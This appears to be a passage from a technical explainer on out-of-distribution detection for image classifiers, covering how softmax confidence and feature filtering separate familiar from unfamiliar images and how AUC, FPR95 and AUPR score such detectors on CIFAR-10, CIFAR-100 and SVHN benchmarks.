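To test whether the arrangement matters in practice, Pearce and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on three classes of handwritten digits. In some versions, they froze the last layer's weight vectors in a chosen arrangement and trained only the other layers. In another, they trained the whole network. The OOD images were small pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but the AUC was high only when the weight vectors were learned or frozen in the even arrangement, so equally accurate networks can differ greatly as detectors. The experiment was small, with three runs per arrangement and one easy task,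 but it gives better evidence of cause than a correlation across existing networks because it varied the arrangement directly.

Evenly spaced class directions are not enough to keep confidence low far from the training data. In another of their examples, a network with only two inputs also learned well-spaced class directions, but its confidence still rose there.

### Filtering

The second mechanism is that a deep network keeps the information that separates its classes and discards much of the rest. A convolutional filter responds most strongly when a patch of its input matches the filter's weights. An unfamiliar image rarely contains the patterns that the later filters learned to detect, so their responses tend to be weak. Some of those patterns may still occur, but seldom in the usual combinations. As a result, the final feature vector tends to be shorter and to align less closely with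 every class direction. Pearce and colleagues found both tendencies in 18-layer residual networks trained on five image datasets.

A shorter feature vector lowers confidence in the same way as a higher temperature. If the constants are zero, halving the vector's length halves every gap between logits, which is equivalent to setting $T=2$.

Pearce and colleagues also tested which images a network is most confident about when any image is possible. They shrank handwritten digits to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, which allows $2^{81}$ possible pictures, and trained a network on them. They generated $2^{27}$ random pictures, about 134 million, and kept the five that the network most confidently classified as each digit. These pictures were noisy but contained recognizable traces of the digits. In a separate test with handwritten digits and Fashion MNIST, adding layers soon stopped improving accuracy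 but continued to improve detection, which fits the idea that deeper networks filter more strongly.

Filtering may also explain why simple diagrams of softmax confidence are misleading. They often show a two-input network whose confidence grows in every direction away from the data. Such a network has almost nothing to filter, and many of the faraway points are scaled-up training points, the case the scaling theorem covers.

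Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) provide independent support in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions tend to approach a constant, which is the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that constant is the share of each class in the training labels. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so the constant is 10% for every label. The tendency held across eight datasets and three loss functions, including squared error.

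Kang and colleagues traced the fall in confidence through the layers of a CIFAR-10 network by adding increasing noise to photographs of automobiles. As the noise increased, the signal from the image shrank in the later layers, and the features aligned less with the directions to which the next layer's weights respond. The output then depended mostly on the network's constants, such as its bias terms, which alone produced a prediction close to each class's share of the training data. For a simplified class of deep ReLU networks, they prove that the final output stays large only if the features at each layer keep a component along one narrow direction.

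Their experiments mostly concern familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as rotated digits and sketches of known objects, so they are more direct evidence for the filtering mechanism than for the detection of new classes. But more recent work on detection reports a similar pattern. *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a detector based on feature statistics, finds that in-distribution images have higher average and peak responses than OOD images across most feature dimensions.

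Filtering can also fail. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, the altered digits produced larger features than the originals, and predictions further from the constant. They also tested a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, and found that blurring the photographs shrank the features but adding specks of noise enlarged them. The network predicted higher ages for the noisier faces, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar image can therefore produce large features if it contains a pattern that the network uses.

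### A formula for the two mechanisms

Pearce and colleagues combine the two mechanisms in one formula. Let $r$ be the length of the feature vector and $c$ its best cosine match with any class direction. If all weight vectors have the same length $a$, the maximum probability is

$$\max_k p_k=\frac{\exp(a r c)}{\exp(a r c)+\sum_{j}\exp(a r\cos\theta_j)}$$

where the sum runs over the other $K-1$ classes. Now assume that each of those classes has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, as it would if the feature vector pointed exactly along its own class direction. Dividing the top and bottom by $\exp(arc)$, and choosing units in which $a=1$, gives

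$$\max_k p_k=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\!\Big(-r\big(\tfrac{1}{K-1}+c\big)\Big)}$$

Ignoring $a$ changes the probabilities but not how the formula ranks images, so it does not affect the AUC. The probability rises with both $r$ and $c$. At $r=0$ it equals $1/K$ for every class, which matches the constant prediction that Kang and colleagues observed for balanced classes.

With ten classes, a long and well-matched feature vector might have $r=10$ and $c=0.95$. The exponent is then $-10\times(0.111+0.95)=-10.6$, and the maximum probability is 0.9998. A weaker and more unusual one might have $r=4$ and $c=0.7$. Its exponent is $-3.24$, and the maximum probability is 0.74. Changing one quantity at a time shows how much each contributes:

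| Feature length $r$ | Best match $c$ | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.886 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.740 |

These values of $r$ and $c$ are only illustrative, but they show that an unusual direction barely lowers the probability when the feature vector is long. The maximum probability may therefore miss useful information about direction. A test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is consistent with this. *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports an AUC of 84.8 for the maximum probability and 90.2 for a score that ignores feature length and uses only the highest cosine similarity between the feature vector and any class's average direction.

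The formula is a simplification whose two assumptions conflict slightly. If the class directions are evenly spread, their weight vectors sum to zero, and so do their cosines with any feature vector. With ten classes and $c=0.7$, the other nine cosines must therefore average −0.078, but the formula sets each to −0.111. Using −0.078 for all nine lowers the second result from 0.74 to 0.71. The error is small here and doesn't change the qualitative prediction. As $r$ falls from 10 to 4 in the example, the top logit drops from 9.5 to 2.8, while the others rise from −1.1 to −0.4. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports this pattern in real networks, where in-distribution images have a higher top logit and OOD images have higher remaining logits.

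### When unfamiliar images keep high confidence

Pearce and colleagues describe three main ways in which the maximum probability can fail. In *softmax extrapolation*, an unfamiliar image produces unusual features that lie further from the class boundaries than those of familiar images, so the model's confidence is high. In *class overlap*, the training classes are hard to tell apart, so many familiar images have low confidence and the unfamiliar ones no longer stand out. In *feature overlap*, a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce the same final features, so no score computed from those features can separate them.

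Pearce and colleagues give a simple example of feature overlap. They trained a network on three classes of Fashion MNIST, including ankle boots, and gave it handwritten digits. The network consistently placed the digits among the boots, with high confidence. Li and colleagues show the same problem with photographs. They trained a network to classify the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy, and used dogs as the OOD images. The dogs' features almost entirely covered the cats', because nothing in the training task required the network to tell the two animals apart. A detector that measured the distance from each feature vector to the nearest class cluster had an AUC of 53.7, barely better than guessing.

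To estimate how much each failure matters, Pearce and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on each of five datasets, using the other four as OOD data. The softmax entropy had a slightly higher average AUC than the maximum probability (88.4 against 87.7). They also fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the training features and flagged images whose features had a low density. This detector can catch unusual features even far from a class boundary, so its gain in AUC over the entropy is an estimate of the combined loss from softmax extrapolation and class overlap. Pearce and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to an AUC of 100 to feature overlap.

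| Training data | AUC, entropy | AUC, feature density | Extrapolation and class overlap | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The paper prints 0.7 for feature overlap on CIFAR-10, which must be a misprint for 10.7, because 100 minus 89.3 is 10.7 and the printed mean of 7.4 is correct only with that value. In its caption, the paper also calls ties from saturated probabilities the dominant cause of failure, although they account for 0.0 points in its results for these networks.

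On average, feature overlap accounted for 7.4 points of the shortfall, compared with 4.2 for extrapolation and class overlap combined. Its effect varied widely between datasets. It was minor for the two simple grayscale datasets and dominant for the color photographs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it accounted for about three quarters of the shortfall.

If the mixture of Gaussians fits the features poorly, the method counts detectable images as overlapping and so overstates feature overlap. Pearce and colleagues tried to limit this error by choosing the mixture's settings according to its AUC on the OOD data, which a detector in use would not have.

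Work by Li and colleagues suggests that some overstatement remains. Using features from ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and counted as true overlap only the errors it still made. A distance-based detector also improved by more than 10 AUC points on average when it used only the feature directions most relevant to each OOD dataset. Many unfamiliar images thus differed from the familiar ones in a few directions, and the other directions hid the difference. Part of the 7.4 points could have the same cause, although nobody can find the relevant directions without examples of the OOD images, and the best directions for one OOD dataset worked poorly on others.

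Class overlap has a larger effect when the training images are ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues mixed handwritten digits with artificial ones that fell between two classes. Softmax confidence then separated the digits from Fashion MNIST with an AUC of 84, compared with about 94 for ordinary digits in Pearce and colleagues' experiments. Natural photographs can cause the same difficulty, since many ImageNet pictures show several objects that could each justify a label. Li and colleagues found that scores based on the logits separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 60. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted an average of more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

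Making features look more like those of a known class can raise the scores of unfamiliar images too, so it does not reliably separate them from familiar ones. Wang and Xiao moved each image's features toward the class region they already matched best and kept the highest score reached along the way, so no image's score could fall. On ImageNet, where they had chosen the settings, this raised the AUC on held-out images from 71.8 to 72.9. With the same settings, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.4 to 88.0, because some unfamiliar images gained more than the familiar ones they were compared with, and the procedure misordered more pairs than it corrected.

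A more promising remedy is to give the network features that it would not learn from its own task. Pearce and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on small collections of satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves. The maximum probability then had a mean AUC of 99.0, and the AUC of the feature density was close to 100, so feature overlap had almost disappeared. These collections look very different from one another, which makes the test easy. Li and colleagues ran a harder test, with ImageNet photographs as the familiar data and similar photographs of other classes as the unfamiliar data. They estimated that indistinguishable features lowered the AUC by more than 5 points, even with a very large network trained on images from across the internet.

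## How AUC scores the detector

A detector with a fixed threshold wrongly flags some in-distribution images and accepts some OOD ones. Raising the threshold makes it accept fewer OOD images but flag more in-distribution ones, so the error rates at one threshold are a poor measure of how good the score is in general. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) combines the error rates at every threshold into one number.

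### From a moving threshold to pairs

The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the share of in-distribution images that the detector accepts against the share of OOD images that it accepts. Suppose a classifier gives four in-distribution images the maximum probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three OOD images 0.97, 0.70 and 0.55. The threshold starts above 0.99, where the detector accepts nothing, and moves down past one score at a time:

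| Score just passed | Source | In-distribution accepted | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | In-distribution | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.97 | OOD | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.95 | In-distribution | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.90 | In-distribution | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | OOD | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | In-distribution | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.55 | OOD | 1 | 1 |

Each in-distribution image moves the curve up by 1/4, and each OOD image moves it right by 1/3. When an OOD image moves the curve right, the curve's height is the share of in-distribution images that score higher than that image. The three heights are 1/4, 3/4 and 1, so the area under the curve is (1/4 + 3/4 + 1)/3, or 0.667.

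Counting pairs gives the same number. Four in-distribution images and three OOD images make 12 pairs. The OOD image at 0.97 scores lower than one in-distribution image, the one at 0.70 scores lower than three, and the one at 0.55 scores lower than all four. The detector therefore ranks 8 of the 12 pairs correctly, which is again 0.667. In general, for $n$ in-distribution scores $s_i$ and $m$ OOD scores $t_j$,

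$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[\mathbf 1\{s_i>t_j\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1\{s_i=t_j\}\Big]$$

*Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) gives this formula for medical tests, where the two groups are patients with and without a disease. For the detector, it estimates the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counted as half.

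Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers report the AUC multiplied by 100. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough and, they say, debatable scale on which 90 to 100 is excellent, 80 to 90 good, 70 to 80 fair and 60 to 70 poor. They also point out that the AUC is the same whichever group counts as positive. Swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pair ranked as before.

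### Ties and rounding

Suppose rounding turns both 0.99 and 0.97 into 1.00 and leaves the other five scores alone. One correctly ranked pair becomes a tie and earns half a point, so the total falls from 8 to 7.5 and the AUC from 0.667 to 0.625. Software has to handle such ties explicitly. *ppAURORA* (2021), a paper on computing AUC from private data, explains that code that assumes no ties gives a result that depends on the order of the samples. Here it would return 8/12 or 7/12, depending on which of the two tied images came first.

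Neural networks produce ties of this kind because computers store numbers with limited precision. With two classes, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 8 at 16-bit precision, 17 at 32-bit and 37 at 64-bit. All images with a larger gap receive the same score. Pearce and colleagues call this *softmax saturation*.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured how often it happens. They used the maximum probability to separate correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary test images, which is a different task from OOD detection but suffers from the same ties. They compared a small convolutional network with a vision transformer, a larger design that had already learned from ImageNet. The results for CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

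| Classifier | Precision | Top probabilities rounded to 1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 16-bit | 41.5 | 92.0 |
| Convolutional network | 32-bit | 1.5 | 93.7 |
| Convolutional network | 64-bit | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Vision transformer | 16-bit | 92.2 | 69.3 |
| Vision transformer | 32-bit | 81.8 | 85.9 |
| Vision transformer | 64-bit | 1.9 | 94.9 |

At the usual 32-bit precision, rounding lowered the transformer's AUC by 9 points but did not lower the convolutional network's. The transformer was more accurate and more confident, so far more of its scores rounded to 1. Pearce and colleagues' 18-layer residual networks also lost nothing, and their networks pretrained on ImageNet lost an average of 0.3 points. Saturation is therefore a small concern for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but it can distort a comparison between two methods if one produces much larger logits.

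Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit precision or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. Converting to 64-bit precision is safer for measuring the AUC of the maximum probability itself, because dividing by a temperature can change the ranking of inputs when there are more than two classes.

### Changes that leave the AUC alone

Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to the scores doesn't change the AUC, because $g(s_i)>g(t_j)$ exactly when $s_i>t_j$, and $g(s_i)=g(t_j)$ exactly when $s_i=t_j$. Every pair therefore gets the same credit. Squaring the seven scores in the example, or taking their logarithms, still leaves 8 of the 12 pairs in the right order.

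This offers another way around saturation. With $\hat y$ as the most likely class,

$$\frac{1}{\max_k p_k}-1=\sum_{j\neq\hat y}\exp\!\big(f_j-f_{\hat y}\big)$$

The sum on the right side falls as the maximum probability rises, so it ranks images in exactly the reverse order. It is also close to 0, and a computer can store numbers near 0 far more precisely than numbers near 1. Flagging images with a high sum gives the AUC of the maximum probability without the artificial ties.

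The rule applies only to functions of the final score. Multiplying all the logits by a constant can change how images rank, because the maximum probability depends on several logits at once. The pictures with logits (10, 8, 0) and (5, 0, 0) changed places when ODIN raised the temperature. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) makes the same point about separating correct from incorrect predictions. In its experiments, networks trained with cross-entropy had larger logits and a slightly higher softmax AUC than the alternatives (about 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.83). A training method that changes the scale of the logits can thus change the AUC even if every image keeps its predicted label.

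### Calibration, thresholds and wrong labels

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. A network whose scores run from 0.9990 to 0.9999 can have the same AUC as one whose scores run from 0.2 to 0.9. The first network would be harder to use, since a tiny error in the threshold could let through most of the OOD images.

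Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, consider this a serious gap. They propose plotting both error rates against the threshold and averaging the areas under the two curves. This measure, the AUTC, is low when the two groups' scores are at opposite ends of the scale. They compared two CIFAR-10 detectors, ODIN and SNGP (a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer), on TinyImageNet photographs. ODIN had the better AUC (99.1 against 97.4), but SNGP had the better AUTC (26.4 against 33.6, where lower is better). One weakness of the AUTC, which they acknowledge, is that rescaling the scores changes it. A developer could therefore improve it by stretching the scale, without ranking any pair better.

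Jaeger and colleagues object that most people want a detector to catch the classifier's wrong answers, but under the OOD test a detector also gets credit for giving a high score to a CIFAR-10 cat that the classifier calls a dog. They recommend measuring the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds, which combines the classifier's accuracy with the quality of the score. AUC isolates the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images, so it is more useful than their measure for studying why detection changed, but less useful for choosing a system to deploy.

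### FPR95

Many papers also report an error rate at one threshold. *FPR95*, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the error rate on one group when the threshold catches 95% of the other. Unlike AUC, it depends on which group is positive, and the literature is divided:

- With in-distribution images as positive, the threshold accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector also accepts. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) defines it this way, and so did the test in which a CIFAR-10 network accepted 48% of house numbers.
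- With OOD images as positive, the threshold flags 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that the detector also flags. Wang and Xiao use this version, as does *What Information Matters?* (2026).

The two definitions give different FPR95 values for the seven scores in the example. With so few images, a 95% true positive rate requires catching every positive. A threshold that accepts all four in-distribution images also accepts two of the three OOD images, so FPR95 is 67%. A threshold that flags all three OOD images also flags three of the four in-distribution images, so FPR95 is 75%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues give an example of two papers that report FPR95 under different definitions.

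The first version is closer to how a detector works in practice, because the threshold comes from in-distribution images alone and stays the same for every OOD collection. The second requires a new threshold for each collection, which a deployed system cannot have. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how widely the miss rate at a fixed threshold can vary between collections. When set to flag 5% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4% of the TinyImageNet photographs and 51% of the house numbers, although its AUC on the house numbers was 89.9, which would normally be considered good.

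AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would choose, including ones that reject half of all ordinary images. FPR95 avoids this by using only one point on the curve, but it can miss differences elsewhere. The two metrics can rank detectors differently, as they did for energy and maximum probability on SVHN.

### When OOD inputs are rare

AUC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. Copying every OOD image ten times multiplies both the number of pairs and the number of correctly ranked pairs by ten, so their ratio stays the same. Researchers often test on roughly equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs, and *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) defines its OOD test on a balanced mixture. In practice, OOD inputs may be far rarer than in these tests.

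The CIFAR-10 network with an AUC of 91.9 flagged 5% of familiar images and 52% of house numbers. At those rates, if it received 100,000 images, of which 100 were house numbers, it would flag 52 of the house numbers and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar images. Only 52 of its 5,047 alarms, or about 1%, would be correct. If half of the images were house numbers, 91% of its alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

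The share of alarms that are right is the *precision*, and the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags is the *recall*. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of detection for network-structured data, computes it as average precision:

$$\text{AUPR}=\sum_j (R_j-R_{j-1})\,P_j$$

Here $P_j$ and $R_j$ are the precision and recall after the detector has flagged everything up to the $j$-th most suspicious score. In the example, the detector's precision is 1, 2/3 and 1/2 after it flags the OOD images at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.97, so the AUPR is 0.722. If each of the four in-distribution scores had ten images instead of one, the precisions would be 1, 2/12 and 3/33, and the AUPR would drop to 0.419, while the AUC would stay at 0.667.

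A random detector has an AUPR about equal to the share of positives, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without that share. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUC of 95 both for CIFAR-10 against scene photographs and for movie reviews against product reviews. With OOD inputs as positive, the AUPR was 97 for the photographs and 60 for the reviews. OOD inputs made up 67% of the first test and 11% of the second, which accounts for at least part of the difference. AUPR also depends on which class is positive. With in-distribution inputs as positive, it was 89 for the photographs and 99 for the reviews.

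Many papers, *What Information Matters?* among them, advise using AUPR when OOD inputs are rare because AUC would look too optimistic. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general form of this advice. They derive a formula for each measure that shows how they differ. With OOD inputs as positive, set the threshold $t$ at the score of a random OOD input. Let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the share of in-distribution inputs flagged at that threshold, $F(t)$ the share of all inputs flagged, and $\pi_{\text{in}}$ the share of inputs that are in-distribution. Then

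$$\text{AUC}=1-\mathbb E_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big],\qquad \text{AUPR}=1-\pi_{\text{in}}\,\mathbb E_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

Dividing by $F(t)$ gives more weight to false alarms at strict thresholds, where the detector flags few inputs. McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping two neighboring images that are ranked in the wrong order always improves the AUC by the same amount, but improves the AUPR more when the pair is nearer the most suspicious end. The choice between the two metrics therefore depends on how the detector is used. AUPR suits a case where a person can check only the 50 most suspicious images each day, because mistakes among those images matter most. It is less suitable when missing an OOD image is very harmful, because it gives the least weight to the OOD images that look most familiar. The rarity of OOD images alone does not determine which metric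 to use, but it is a reason to report precision.

### Corrected and spoiled pairs

When a change to the classifier raises or lowers the AUC, the pairs show where the difference comes from. Wang and Xiao call a pair *corrected* if the old scores ranked it wrongly and the new ones rank it correctly, and *spoiled* if the reverse happened. When there are no ties,

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{new}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{old}}=\Pr(\text{corrected})-\Pr(\text{spoiled})$$

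Pairs that keep their order don't affect the change in AUC, no matter how far their scores move. To handle ties, Wang and Xiao count each one as wrongly ranked, then add half the change in the share of tied pairs. In the rounding example, one of the 12 pairs goes from correctly ranked to tied, so the AUC changes by −1/12 + 1/24, or −0.042, falling from 0.667 to 0.625.

The AUC can fall even when the average scores appear to improve. Suppose a change raises the in-distribution score of 0.60 to 0.69 and the OOD score of 0.97 to 0.995. The in-distribution average rises by 0.0225 and the OOD average by only 0.0083, which looks like an improvement. But 0.69 is still below the OOD score of 0.70, so the change corrects no pair, while 0.995 is now above the in-distribution score of 0.99, so one correctly ranked pair becomes incorrect. The AUC falls from 8/12 to 7/12.

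Real changes can also affect only a small share of the pairs. For one CIFAR-10 network, Wang and Xiao's procedure of moving features toward the nearest class region fixed the order of 0.57% of the pairs but reversed 2.17% that had been correct. AUC therefore fell by the difference, 1.60 points. The same calculation works for any two sets of scores for the same images, including scores from networks trained with different likelihoods.

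A very small change can reverse only pairs whose scores were already almost equal. Wang and Xiao turn this into a formula. Let the new score be $s_0(x)+\eta\,r(x)$, where $\eta$ is the size of the change and $r(x)$ is its effect on image $x$. Let $M_0=s_0(x_{\text{in}})-s_0(x_{\text{out}})$ be the old gap between a random in-distribution image and a random OOD image. Under smoothness conditions,

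$$\frac{d\,\text{AUC}}{d\eta}\bigg|_{\eta=0}=p_{M_0}(0)\;\mathbb E\big[r(x_{\text{in}})-r(x_{\text{out}})\,\big|\,M_0=0\big]$$

The first factor is the density of pairs in which both images have the same score. The second is the average increase in the in-distribution image's score relative to the OOD image's score within those pairs. If an OOD image scores far below every in-distribution image, its score can rise a lot without affecting the AUC.

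To test this, Wang and Xiao nudged image features slightly away from the nearest class average, which lowered the scores. On CIFAR-10, OOD scores fell further than in-distribution scores on average over all pairs, but in-distribution scores fell further in the 5% of pairs with the closest scores, and the AUC fell by 0.006 points. In 14 of 15 runs, the direction in the closest 5% matched the direction of the AUC change. No AUC change exceeded a quarter of a point and the runs shared images, so the agreement illustrates the formula but does not show how well it predicts larger changes.

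### Sampling error and differences between training runs

An AUC from a finite test set is an estimate. Cho and colleagues review several formulas for its standard error. One of them, due to Hanley and McNeil, needs only the AUC, written $\theta$, and the two sample sizes. Without ties, and with $n$ images in each group, it gives

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n-1)\Big(\frac{\theta}{2-\theta}+\frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}-2\theta^2\Big)}{(n-1)^2}$$

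For an AUC of 0.90 with 100 images in each group, the standard error is 0.023, so a 95% interval extends about 4.5 points either way. With 10,000 images in each group, as in a test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the interval extends about 0.4 points either way. Precision depends on the number of images rather than the 100 million pairs they form, because each image appears in 10,000 pairs. When two detectors score the same images, their errors are correlated, so a comparison should account for this, for example with DeLong's method, which Cho and colleagues describe.

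This error covers only the choice of test images. Retraining the same network from a different random start can change the AUC far more. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained ten 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracies were similar, but the AUC of the maximum probability on house numbers ranged from 83.3 to 89.7, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about ten times the sampling error for a test of that size. On photographs of places, their AUCs were all between 87.5 and 88.3, so the variation depends heavily on the OOD images.

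Such variation can change which detector does better. With thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN wrongly accepted 56% of the house numbers in one of the ten networks, while the maximum probability accepted 66%. In another network, ODIN accepted 72% and the maximum probability 68%. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) repeated its experiments 1,000 times with different random choices and found that chance largely determined which of the leading methods would win a typical comparison based on five runs.

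AUC also depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks trained in different ways and found that a major part of the variation in AUC came from the particular combination of detector, training method and OOD data. Some top-ranked detectors were mediocre on networks trained with a method that didn't suit the detector.

In a comparison of two training methods, the number of runs can matter more than the number of test images. If each method has five independent runs and AUC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.6 points. A 2-point gap on SVHN could then easily be due to chance, even if it is much larger than the sampling error from the test images.

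## CIFAR-100 and SVHN as near and far tests

A detector's AUC depends on which unfamiliar images it has to reject. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, two common choices are CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images, and SVHN, which contains dissimilar images of house numbers. Izmailov and colleagues used both to test their HMC samples.

### The three datasets

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton built CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures from the web. Yuval Netzer and colleagues made SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, by cropping digits out of Google Street View photographs.

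| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Animals and vehicles | Animals, plants, people, household objects, vehicles, scenes | Digits on buildings |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Image size | 32 × 32, color | 32 × 32, color | 32 × 32, color |
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 73,257 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 26,032 |

CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, which is one reason that classifiers make more mistakes on it.

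CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN images are all the same size, so a CIFAR-10 network can take the other two datasets without resizing. Resizing can spoil a test by leaving visible artifacts that make the images trivial to detect. For this reason, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, left out two once-popular sets of shrunken photographs.

### What makes a test near or far

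*Near-OOD* data resemble the training data in content and style, while *far-OOD* data are clearly different. Zhang and colleagues class CIFAR-100 as near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because both datasets show specific objects. The two datasets also come from the same source and differ little in style, so CIFAR-100 mainly tests the detection of new classes. SVHN is far-OOD because its house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in subject and in low-level properties such as color and texture.

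Some CIFAR-100 classes are very close to CIFAR-10 ones. Wolves and foxes resemble dogs, and lions, tigers and leopards resemble cats. The closest case is the pickup truck. CIFAR-10's makers restricted its truck class to large trucks and also excluded pickups from its automobile class. A pickup is therefore formally a new class, and a network that confidently calls one a truck counts as having failed, even though many users would accept that answer.

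The formal definition that Zhang and colleagues propose doesn't resolve this. It treats data as out-of-distribution if nearly all of their image-label pairs fall where the training distribution has almost no probability. A picture labeled "pickup truck" qualifies because CIFAR-10 has no such label, but the detector receives only the picture, which might pass for a CIFAR-10 truck.

Pickups can't lower the AUC much, however. They make up 1% of CIFAR-100, and the AUC is an average over OOD images, so even if every pickup scored above every CIFAR-10 image, the AUC would fall by only 1 point. Ten equally confusing classes could lower it by 10 points.

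The basis for the near and far labels can differ between benchmarks. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues assigned them based on the datasets' content. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so there they used how well existing detectors performed on each dataset. The near group is therefore harder than the far group by construction on ImageNet, but it could turn out to be easier on CIFAR-10.

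### The OpenOOD protocol

Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers from major conferences and found no consistent choice of test datasets. Some researchers had also tuned their detectors on the OOD images they used for the final test, which makes the results too optimistic. OpenOOD v1.5 specifies which datasets to use and keeps the tuning data separate from the test data.

For CIFAR-10, the protocol trains an 18-layer residual network for 100 passes through the 50,000 training images, using cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. It does this three times with different random seeds, whereas the first version of OpenOOD used a single run. The three standard networks correctly classify an average of 95.06% of test images.

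Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 1,000 are used for validation and 9,000 for testing. The near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes and set aside another 1,000, from 20 classes, as OOD validation data. None of those 20 classes appears in the OOD test data. The far group consists of SVHN, MNIST (handwritten digits), a collection of textures, and Places365 (scene photographs), from which they removed 1,305 overlapping images. They list no removals from CIFAR-100, so its pickup truck images remain in the test.

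Researchers use the validation images to choose a detector's settings, such as ODIN's temperature. The maximum probability has no settings to choose, so this tuning can't inflate its results. Under these rules, ODIN's average AUC for a CIFAR-10 classifier is 82.9 on the near group and 88.0 on the far group, both lower than the maximum probability's.

### How well the maximum probability does

Wang and Xiao report the results for each dataset separately. They used the three official networks, so their figures add detail to the same experiment but don't independently replicate it. FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images.

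| OOD images | Group | AUC, CIFAR-10 classifier | FPR95, CIFAR-10 classifier | AUC, CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | Near | 87.19 | 53.09 | 78.47 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Near | 88.87 | 43.25 | 82.07 |
| MNIST | Far | 92.63 | 23.64 | 76.08 |
| SVHN | Far | 91.46 | 25.80 | 78.42 |
| Places365 | Far | 88.92 | 42.47 | 79.23 |
| Textures | Far | 89.89 | 34.97 | 77.32 |

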